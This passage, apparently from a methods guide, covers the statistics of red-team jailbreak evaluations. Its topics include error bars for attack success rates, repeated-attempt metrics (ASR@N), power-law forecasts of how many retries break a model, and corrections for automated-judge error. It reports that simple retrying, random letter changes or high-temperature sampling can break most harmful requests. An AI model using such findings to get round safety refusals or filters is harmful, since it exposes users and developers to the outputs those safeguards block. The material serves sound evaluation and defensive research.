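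Adding base requests helps much more than adding wordings. At a correlation of 0.3, a test that still had 400 prompts but used 80 base requests in 5 wordings each would have a standard error of 3.6 points and a z of 2.2. At the same correlation, a test with 40 base requests would have a standard error of at least 4.2 points, no matter how many wordings it used.

Clustering also matters when no attack succeeds. If the 100 failed attacks were ten base requests in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of a request always gave the same result, the test would be equivalent to 0 successes in 10 independent attempts. The upper limit of the Wilson interval would then be 28% instead of 3.7%.

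### Variation between prompts and between responses

Even with independent prompts, both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the responses affect the gap between A and B. Wang calls these data noise and prediction noise.

Testers can reduce prediction noise by averaging several responses to each prompt. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Either pairing the results or averaging many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. On a test of 500 math problems, with about 1,000 answers to each, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from the randomness of the answers.

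The gains can be even larger for closely related models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same coding model. The paired z was 1.7 with one answer per problem and rose to 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive stages of training.

For A and B, the benefit depends on how consistent their responses are. If both models followed the U-shaped pattern from Wang's skill tests, the results would be:

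| Responses per prompt from each model | Standard error of the gap (points) | z for a gap of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 6.4 |
| Unlimited | 1.03 | 7.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few responses. The remaining 1.03 points come from the choice of prompts, and only new prompts can reduce them. If the models always responded the same way to a given prompt, extra responses would not help.

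The tester should average the responses to each prompt and treat the average as one observation. Treating five responses to each of 400 prompts as 2,000 independent results would give a standard error of 1.08 points instead of 1.42. The lower figure would be correct for 2,000 different prompts, which would be a better test if the tester could write that many.

Randomness in the responses also limits how much clustering can widen the error bars, because separate responses share no randomness even when the prompts are nearly identical. Under the U-shaped pattern, this randomness accounts for about 82% of the variance in the paired differences, so the correlation between wordings couldn't exceed about 0.18. At that maximum, z for the 40 base requests would fall only to about 2.0. A correlation of 0.3 would require models that respond more consistently to the same prompt. Testers can start to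 estimate this consistency with as few as two responses per prompt.

Across Wang's model pairs, the total standard error of the gap between two models was usually about the same as that of one model's own score. For A and B, this rule gives 2.29 points, close to the actual 2.42. It could help readers who have only the two published rates. But Wang observed it only in skill tests and made no correction for related questions, so it may not hold for attacks.

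### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Testers can make responses more consistent by lowering the model's temperature, but this often shifts prediction noise to another source of error instead of removing it.

Miller explains why with a test of true-or-false questions. At a temperature of 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks its more likely answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance with one answer per question stays the same. Averaging many answers to each question could reduce that total by two thirds at a temperature of 1, but it doesn't help at a temperature of 0, because the model gives the same answer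 every time.

Wang found this pattern in real results on a test of reasoning about code. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures tested, but most of it came from the models' answers at 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2.

Lowering the temperature can also change the rate. In another of Miller's examples, a model's average score rises from 67% to 75% only because of the rounding. If a model had a 30% chance of answering each of 400 attack prompts with a simple yes and a 70% chance of answering no, its ASR at a temperature of 0 would be zero, but attackers using the model at its normal setting would still succeed 30% of the time.

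Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0, compared with 90% at a temperature of 1. But responses at 0 show how the model behaves at a setting that users may not be using. Across his four models, full compliance with harmful requests was least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as compliance. Testers should therefore use the temperature at which people will use the model, and collect more responses if they need more precision.

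### Mixed models

When many models answer the same prompts, an analyst can estimate the strength of each prompt as well as the vulnerability of each model. In its simplest form, the statistical model for this would be

log( p_ij / (1 − p_ij) ) = v_i + a_j,

where p_ij is the chance that prompt j succeeds against model i, v_i is the model's vulnerability and a_j is the prompt's strength. The analyst treats the strengths as random draws from a bell curve, which stands in for the wider population of prompts. Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model.

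Keller and colleagues fitted such models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on similar questions in general. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who cares only about the fixed questions should count only the randomness in the answers, which gives a narrower interval. The test of A and B can't provide that interval because it had only one response per prompt.

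For generalized accuracy, the mixed models gave about the same estimates as simple averages but with narrower intervals, because they rely on more assumptions. A mixed model like the one above assumes that a prompt that is strong against one AI model is strong against all of them, after accounting for differences in their overall vulnerability. That is plausible for hard exam questions but questionable for jailbreaks, since testers often develop a jailbreak against one model. An analyst would need to add terms for prompts that work especially well against particular models, and would need more data to estimate those terms.

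The estimates for individual questions can also reveal problems with a test. NIST reports that, on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. A red team could use the same kind of estimates to check its assumptions about which disguises are strongest.

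Researchers have started to use mixed models on safety benchmarks too. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own baseline because the same prompts appear under different conditions. Related methods can make better use of a few runs of a single system. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) models the spread of success probabilities across tasks as a mixture of beta distributions, and its estimates from 5 trials per task closely followed those from 80.

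### The choice of judge

Collecting more prompts and responses can't remove an error that affects all of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied errors from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors, which ignore these choices, were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were about two to three times as large.

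Messing showed the effect on coverage using 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Three AI judges scored every match under five versions of their instructions, and Messing treated the average of all 15 combinations as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one version had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78% with 2,000. The extra matches narrowed the intervals but left them centered on one judge's scores.

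The safety test used 141 responses from four models to 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, which funded the research. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the estimated safety rate. Disagreements over particular responses added 17%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12%. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. Running every combination eight times with five versions of the instructions would cost 120 times as much as the basic design but reduce the error by only another 5%.

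These figures are for a single model's rate, so they may overstate the problem for a comparison. If a strict judge adds 5 points to the rates of both A and B, the gap doesn't change. The gap changes only if judges differ in how they treat the two models, for example if one judge mistakes A's style of refusal for compliance. Messing's analysis doesn't measure this kind of disagreement. Suppose this disagreement typically moved the gap by 3 points. The standard error would then be √(2.42² + 3²), or 3.9 points, and z would be 2.1 instead of 3.3. With 40,000 prompts, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.24 points, but the true standard error would still be about 3.

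### Comparing a model with itself

Testers can check some of their error bars without a simulation by running the same model twice and treating the runs as if they came from two different models. The true gap is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero about 5% of the time.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) checked the error bars by running 40 versions and settings of two small open models twice on three sets of questions. Two sets tested whether the model seeks power for itself and whether it accepts human oversight, each with 30 questions in six paraphrases. The third had 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. To allow for clustering, Kaplan calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions together with their paraphrases. The interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases for power-seeking,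 1 of 40 for oversight and none of 40 for harmful requests. Chance alone would produce about 2 in each set, so the intervals were not too narrow for comparing repeated runs.

This check covers only the randomness in responses and scoring. Both runs use the same questions, so the check can't show whether the intervals are wide enough to account for the choice of questions.

Kaplan found that the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in comparisons. Kaplan measured how often one judge gave a different score when it scored the same replies again, while Messing measured how much different judges disagreed. Their results can both be true, because a judge can be very consistent and still be much stricter than others.

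A red team could run the same check on A with its 400 prompts. Under Wang's U-shaped pattern, two runs of A would disagree on about 84 prompts, nearly as many as the 96 on which A and B disagreed. But the 84 would usually split almost evenly, leaving a gap of about 2.3 points between the runs, whereas the 96 split 64 to 32, a gap of 8 points.

The two models should also run under the same conditions. In Kaplan's study, results for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server sessions. If a red team tests A this month and compares the results with last month's results for B, some of the gap may come from the change of session.

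## Experiments with repeated attempts

In the test of A and B, each prompt got one attempt. A real attacker whose prompt fails can send it again or reword it, and needs only one success. Red teams therefore often report ASR@N, the share of base requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. A model that looks more vulnerable than another at one attempt can look much less vulnerable at a hundred.

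### Why the ranking can change

Models C and D are two more invented examples. Every prompt has a 2% chance of succeeding against C on each attempt. Against D, 5% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do.

| Attempts per prompt | ASR@N for C | ASR@N for D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 5% |

D looks two and a half times as vulnerable as C at one attempt, but C becomes the more vulnerable of the two at the third attempt and is far more vulnerable by the hundredth. Each ranking is correct for its number of attempts, so a company worried about users who give up after one refusal should prefer C, and a company worried about persistent attackers should prefer D.

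The table follows from a short calculation. If a prompt has success probability θ and the attempts are independent, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. The expected ASR@N is one minus the average of this over all prompts:

ASR@N = 1 − ∫ (1 − θ)^N f(θ) dθ,

where f describes how the success probabilities vary from prompt to prompt. At N = 1 this is just the average of θ, the ordinary attack success probability. At larger N the rest of the distribution matters too, especially how many prompts have a probability close to zero. (If the attacker rewords the request at random each time, θ is the average success probability over the rewordings, and the formula is the same.)

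For a given one-attempt rate, ASR@N is highest when all prompts are equally effective and lowest when each prompt either always or never works, because then retrying makes no difference. So at ten attempts per prompt, A's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 97%, and B's from 22% to 92%. The original test is consistent with either model being worse at ten attempts. If both models followed the U-shaped pattern that Wang found in skill tests, A would still be worse, at about 62% to B's 50%. But if only A followed it and every prompt had the same 22% chance against B, B would be worse, at 92% to A's 62%.

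### Comparisons with unequal numbers of attempts

Some published comparisons use different values of N for the attacks they compare. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta, while a well-known rival attack succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack had 392 attempts at each request (eight responses at each of 49 settings that control how the model picks its words), while the rival had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The two percentages therefore don't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have given the rival 392 attempts as well.

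Chouldechova and colleagues then ran the same 100 requests on two Llama 2 models, collecting 49 responses to each request at each of the 49 settings. The one-attempt rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, leaving fewer requests with almost no chance. In effect, the model became less like D and more like C.

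In a separate run, they sent 160 undisguised requests from a study by Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% against this model with about 50 attempts per request, and many others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but repetition seems about as effective as some sophisticated attacks.

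Llama 2 came out in 2023, so its 83% doesn't show how current models respond to repeated attempts. The point about unequal numbers of attempts doesn't depend on the model.

ASR@N also assumes that the attacker can recognize a success among many failures. Huang and colleagues had a separate model pick the most promising of the 392 responses and counted only that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own runs that this lowered the rate only modestly compared with counting any success. The judge's mistakes matter more as N grows. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals as successes would produce an ASR@100 of 63% against a model that never complies.

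### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Trying every request 1,000 times is expensive, so testers would like to forecast ASR@1,000 from fewer attempts. Putting each request's observed share of successes into the formula as its θ gives a forecast that is too low, because it treats requests that haven't succeeded yet as impossible. A request with a 0.5% chance per attempt will fail 100 times in a row 61% of the time. Its estimated θ would then be zero, although it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. In practice, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is nearly the same as the result at 100.

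Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the whole distribution of success probabilities instead of estimating each probability separately. They assume this distribution is Beta(a, b), so the number of successes for each request follows the beta-binomial formula used earlier for new prompts. The likelihood of k successes in n attempts is proportional to B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b). They multiply these likelihoods over all requests and choose the a and b that make the product largest. A request with no successes is then evidence that low probabilities are common, not proof that its own probability is zero.

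With a Beta distribution, the integral has an exact solution:

1 − ASR@N = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / (Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N this is close to a constant times N^(−a). The share of requests that are still unbroken therefore shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. If a is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut it in half, and if a is 1, they cut it to a tenth. (One passage in the paper has this backwards and associates a small a with rapidly growing risk, but the formulas are right.)

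The constant depends on both a and b, so errors in either would affect the forecast. The version that usually worked best, the anchored estimator, replaces the constant with the rate already observed at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

Suppose 75% of requests have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts, and a is 0.37. Ten times as many attempts should shrink the remaining 25% by a factor of 10^0.37, or 2.3, to about 11%, so the forecast is that 89% of requests will have succeeded after 1,000 attempts.

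Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts at every request in each combination to measure ASR@1,000 accurately, then tried to forecast it from 100 randomly chosen attempts per request. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, according to the abstract and the 12 errors in the results table, although the introduction gives 1.25. The naive forecasts were off by 12.04 points on average.

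The forecasts were too low in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the worst case, the forecast was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is, though these errors were small for a tenfold extrapolation.

The same formula can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of the requests. Using data from 200 attempts per request, the method forecast that one attack would need 466 attempts to break 95% of the requests, and it needed 484. In two other cases, the method forecast 382 attempts when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

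### Reversals in measured results

Feng and colleagues report a reversal between attack methods, not between the models being attacked. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a trained attack model succeeded more often with one attempt than random changes to the letters of a request did. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the attack model.

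Their tables also imply a reversal between the two target models, which they don't discuss. The rates below are for the random letter changes under one of the two judges. Those for 1 to 100 attempts come from the fitted Beta distributions, and those for 1,000 attempts were measured.

| Attempts per request | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 100 | 77% | 82% |
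| 1,000 | 92.6% | 97.6% |

GPT-4.1 mini looks three times as vulnerable at one attempt, but the fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts. The final gap is only 5 percentage points, or about 8 of the 159 requests. Under the other judge, the two models finished almost level, at 88.6% and 88.0%, although their fitted one-attempt rates were 13% and 3%. Llama 3.1 8B therefore clearly caught up under both judges, but clearly overtook GPT-4.1 mini under only one.

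A similar thing happened with two defenses for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tried 100 requests 100 times each. A defense called SAGE, which has the model assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts, and a separate classifier that screens requests stopped 95.6%. Yet at least one attempt got through on 12 requests with SAGE and on 10 with the classifier. The attempts that got past SAGE, about 20 in all, were spread thinly across those requests, much as they would be with C, while the classifier let through about 440, a concentration closer to D.

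The difference between 12 broken requests with SAGE and 10 with the classifier could not be significant in a McNemar test on the 100 requests, however many requests were broken under both defenses, but SAGE's roughly twentyfold advantage at one attempt had disappeared. This is probably because SAGE makes its safety decision within the model's own randomly worded response, so every retry produces a new decision. The classifier receives the same prompt each time and gives the same verdict. When Zhang and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0, which removes most of this randomness, the number of broken requests fell from 12 to 0 with SAGE but only from 10 to 9 with the classifier.

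### Attempts that are not really different

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Zhang and colleagues discovered that the attempts in an early version of their experiment were not. One of their attacks sent the same prompt every time, and they ran the model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the 100 attempts at each request were essentially one attempt repeated 100 times. Reading the responses would not have revealed this, since each was a genuine response from the model. The team raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

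This mistake makes ASR@100 almost the same as ASR@1. A tester who made it with C would find that about 2% of prompts succeed within 100 attempts, when the true rate for C is 87%, and would conclude that C resists repeated attempts as well as D does. Fitting a Beta distribution wouldn't help, because each prompt would appear to succeed either always or never, so the forecast success rate would barely rise with more attempts.

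Zhang and colleagues recommend a simple check for whether attempts are independent, by counting the distinct responses to each request, taking the median across requests and dividing it by the number of attempts. In the corrected experiment, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A filter can lower the ratio without any mistake in the experiment, because it returns the same stock refusal whenever it blocks a request. Attempts may still be dependent when the ratio is high, since a model can word the same decision in many ways.

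Testers who have stored M genuine attempts at a request, k of them successful, can calculate the chance of at least one success in any smaller number N without running the model again:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts out of M. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the chance for 10 attempts is 19%. Averaging over requests gives the whole curve from 1 to M attempts, so a red team that has run 100 attempts has no reason to publish only the last point.

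Attempts also stop being independent when attackers learn from failures. Many automated attacks revise the prompt after each refusal, so their later attempts should be better than their early ones. Forecasts based on independent attempts don't cover such attacks and would probably underestimate how often they succeed.

### Whether the Beta distribution fits

Any forecast far beyond the data depends on the requests that are hardest to break. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived this dependence in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The chance that a given request is still unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N. But easy requests break early, so nearly all those left have tiny success probabilities. They proved that the share of requests still unbroken follows a power law N^(−a) at large N if the density of success probabilities θ is proportional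 to θ^(a−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A Beta distribution has this form near zero.

Not every model follows a power law. In earlier jailbreak data on 159 HarmBench requests, the success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the allowed attempts, so no nearly unbreakable requests slowed the rise. C is an extreme case, with 13% of requests still unbroken after 100 attempts and less than two in a billion after 1,000.

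Feng and colleagues checked the Beta assumption in their own data, and it passed in 9 of the 12 combinations. The largest forecasting error, 6 points, came from one of the other three.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested the assumption over many more attempts. Biroli attacked two small Qwen models with 400 requests, adding random noise to each attempt. He then compared forecasts based on up to 100 noisy versions of each request with results from 10,000. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent of the power law should settle at a constant. For at least one of the models, it rose from about 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of leveling off.

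A model that assumes roughly log-normal success probabilities, with fewer requests very close to zero, did better than the Beta distribution. Its forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta forecasts were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two Qwen models. If attacks generally behave this way, Beta forecasts will tend to be too low at large N. Most of the errors in Feng and colleagues' results are in this direction.

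The practical difference between the two forecasts may be small. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and after that fewer than one request in a thousand remained unbroken. On the larger model, they diverged within a few hundred attempts. The Beta method seems good enough for extrapolating to ten times as many attempts, but a forecast for a million attempts based on 100 would depend almost entirely on the assumed distribution.

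Biroli's model also gives a general rule for when rankings reverse. If two models are equally resistant to a typical request, the one whose resistance varies more from request to request is more vulnerable to a few attempts and less vulnerable to many. This is because the requests it resists least succeed immediately, but the requests it resists most take more attempts than the other model's hardest requests.

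### How much depends on the set of requests

A Beta distribution implies that every request succeeds eventually, so it can't describe a model like D, on which 95% of prompts never succeed. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a group of unbreakable requests, so that ASR@N levels off below 100%. But 100 attempts are not enough to tell an unbreakable request from one with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, which has a 90% chance of failing all 100. Whether the curve levels off may have to remain an assumption until someone runs more attempts.

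The number of requests also affects how the unbroken share declines. Other researchers had reported that after many attempts, the decline switches from a power law to a much faster exponential. Biroli argues that this switch happens because the set of requests is limited. Once nearly all of them have succeeded, the hardest request determines the rest of the curve, and the decline for one request is always exponential. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests, the switch came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

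For the same reason, small differences near 100% mean little. If two models reach 97% and 99% on 159 requests, the gap comes from about three requests, and a different set of requests might reverse it.

When the total number of attempts is fixed, testing more requests is often better than making more attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated the exponent most precisely by making about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With real data and 100 attempts per request, cutting the set from 159 requests to 80 raised the average forecasting error from 1.7 points to 2.1, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9.

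### Rare failures among many prompts

Developers face a related problem when huge numbers of people each send different prompts, mostly once. The risk then comes from the few prompts most likely to succeed, whereas ASR@N at large N depends on the requests least likely to succeed. A test of 1,000 prompts may find no successes even if some of the millions of other prompts the model will receive would work.

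In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how effective the best of these unseen prompts will be. They first measure the success probability of every test prompt, including those that failed. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so they can measure even a one-in-a-million chance. They then use a result from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. If p is the highest success probability expected among n prompts, −log p should shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They estimate this factor from the ten most effective test prompts.

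For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of success and the best of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The logarithm of the chance has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2% and the best of 100,000 about 1.7%. A model that looked safe in testing would then be vulnerable in use.

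Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, the versions without safety training. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That share was 72% over a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 prompts. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most effective ones.

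With a tenfold error, a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate of 0.1% or 10%, so the method could separate two models only if their rates of rare failure differed greatly. It could still be useful when neither model fails on any test prompt, because both ASRs would be zero and a McNemar test would have no discordant prompts to count.

These forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied this kind of forecast to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to predict the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested. Such errors can arise when the prompts people send include a rare kind that the test set lacks. The paper proposes training models to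 fail more predictably, by repeatedly splitting the training prompts into a small set and a large one and measuring the error in using the small set to forecast the worst failures in the large one. This made the forecasts much more accurate, with little or no loss of safety or performance.

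## Audits of whether the rates measure the same thing

The comparison of models A and B has so far assumed that the judge makes no mistakes, that all 400 prompts ask for something harmful, and that the testers ran them correctly on both models. Researchers who audited published red-team studies found problems with each assumption. Unlike sampling error, most of these problems do not shrink when testers add prompts.

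### How a judge can create a gap

A judge can miss a successful attack or raise a false alarm on a safe response. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it catches, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. If a model's attack success probability is α, the judge flags a share TPR of the successes and a share FPR of everything else. Chouldechova and colleagues add the two to get the ASR that testers should expect:

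expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

They give the example of two systems that both fail on half of all prompts. A judge that is 80% accurate on each system can still report an average ASR of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and flags 16% of its safe responses, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and flags 30% of its safe responses. Most of the judge's mistakes are then misses for the first system and false alarms for the second.

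The gap between A and B could arise in the same way. Suppose both models truly fail on 20% of prompts and the judge catches 90% of the failures, but it wrongly flags 15% of A's safe responses and only 5% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 80 | 80 |
| True failures that the judge catches | 72 | 72 |
| Safe responses | 320 | 320 |
| False alarms | 48 | 16 |
| Total flagged | 120 | 88 |
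| ASR | 30% | 22% |

These are the rates from the test, so the judge alone would account for the whole gap. The p-value of 0.001 would still be correct, because the judge does flag A more often. More prompts would only narrow the error bars around this false gap.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both models, subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives

expected gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap.

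A true gap would then look smaller than it is. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8 points. Kaplan assumes equal error rates when comparing a model with a later version of itself, so that the judge's biases cancel. This assumption is more plausible for two versions of one model than for models from different companies, which may refuse in different styles.

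### Whether judges treat models differently

Style does affect false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, had people check 500 of an AI judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe, or 14%. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something harmless on the same subject, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous. A model that usually explains its refusals could therefore trigger many more false alarms than one that refuses briefly, so the invented rates of 15% and 5% are plausible.

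Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

In another case, a difference between two models was no longer significant when people did the judging. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge put the failure rates at about 12.5% for o1 and 21% for Claude (p = 0.004), while human reviewers put them at 8% and 10% (p = 0.38). The automated judge had overstated Claude's failure rate by 11 points and o1's by less than 5. Beyer and colleagues read the automated results off a graph, and they consider the original study's overall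 conclusions sound because it also used larger internal datasets.

Beyer and colleagues also compared two popular judges on 5.27 million responses from 25 models to 10 attacks. The difference between the two judges' ASRs depended heavily on the model, reaching 24 points for some, and varied even among models built from the same original. The judges can't both be right, but without human labels the researchers couldn't tell which was wrong.

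*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for judges. An automated judge had flagged 6,642 responses from four open models under five attacks as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. That is 22%, although the paper gives the harmful share as 78%. On a sample of these responses in which half were harmful, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. For responses to undisguised requests, one judge's accuracy was 45% on Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on a larger Gemma model.

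These figures probably understate how well judges do in an ordinary test. The first judge had already flagged every response in the sample, so the sample contained few of the plain refusals that judges easily recognize. The figures do show that judges struggle with difficult responses. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

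False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Biroli checked by hand 500 of the 4 million responses from an experiment. One judge had flagged about 174,000 of the 4 million, and only about 14% of those were harmful. This implies an FPR of only about 4%, but real successes were so rare that false alarms outnumbered them six to one. About 79% of the responses flagged by a second judge were harmful, but it found only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one of the judges had caught. For a very safe model, the ASR may therefore mostly measure the judge's mistakes.

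Other studies found that rankings mostly hold when the judge changes. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests in Bengali, two judges scored the same 15,822 responses. They gave overall ASRs of 53.6% and 50.0% but ranked the models almost identically. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of a judge's instructions on six models. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, while those in the middle sometimes swapped. For requests involving copyrighted text, the share of responses judged harmful varied by almost 40 percentage points depending on the wording of the judge's instructions.

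*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped verdicts at random in 1,000 simulations, and the rankings stayed stable. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't rule out systematic bias, which could create the gap between A and B. Two AI judges that agree could also share a bias. Judge error seems unlikely to reverse the order of a very safe model and a very unsafe one, but it could easily produce an 8-point gap between two models in the middle.

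### Correcting the rates

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula for the expected ASR to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It gives (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 20%, for A and (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), also 20%, for B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the judge does better than random guessing. If the judge guesses at random, TPR and FPR are equal and the denominator is zero.

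In practice, testers have to estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of responses that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. In red-team terms, it is

[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where n is the number of responses in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe responses and successful attacks in the human-labeled sample.

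Suppose people label another 200 responses from each model and find 160 safe responses and 40 successful attacks. The standard error then rises from 2.3 to 4.5 points for A's rate and from 2.4 to 4.9 points for the gap. The corrected gap is zero, with a 95% interval from about −10 to 10 points. The FPR adds more uncertainty than the TPR because most responses are safe. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot sample first, then labeling more of whichever kind of response will reduce the uncertainty most.

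For A, the correction is actually less precise than ignoring the judge. The 200 human labels alone would give A's rate with a standard error of 2.8 points. A newer method called PPI++ combines both sources of information:

rate = human rate in the labeled sample + λ × (judge's rate in the test − judge's rate in the labeled sample).

The weight λ is smaller when the judge is worse, so with a useless judge the estimate is the human rate. For A, this method would lower the standard error to about 2.4 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula for yes-or-no verdicts. However, PPI++ needs separate human labels for each model. Lee and colleagues also show that methods of this kind can be biased if the labeled responses differ systematically from those in the test.

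Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for both models saves work, but it cannot remove a false gap and can enlarge it, because the correction divides the observed gap by TPR − FPR. With an average FPR of 10%, the corrected rates for A and B would be 25% and 15%, and the false gap would grow from 8 points to 10.

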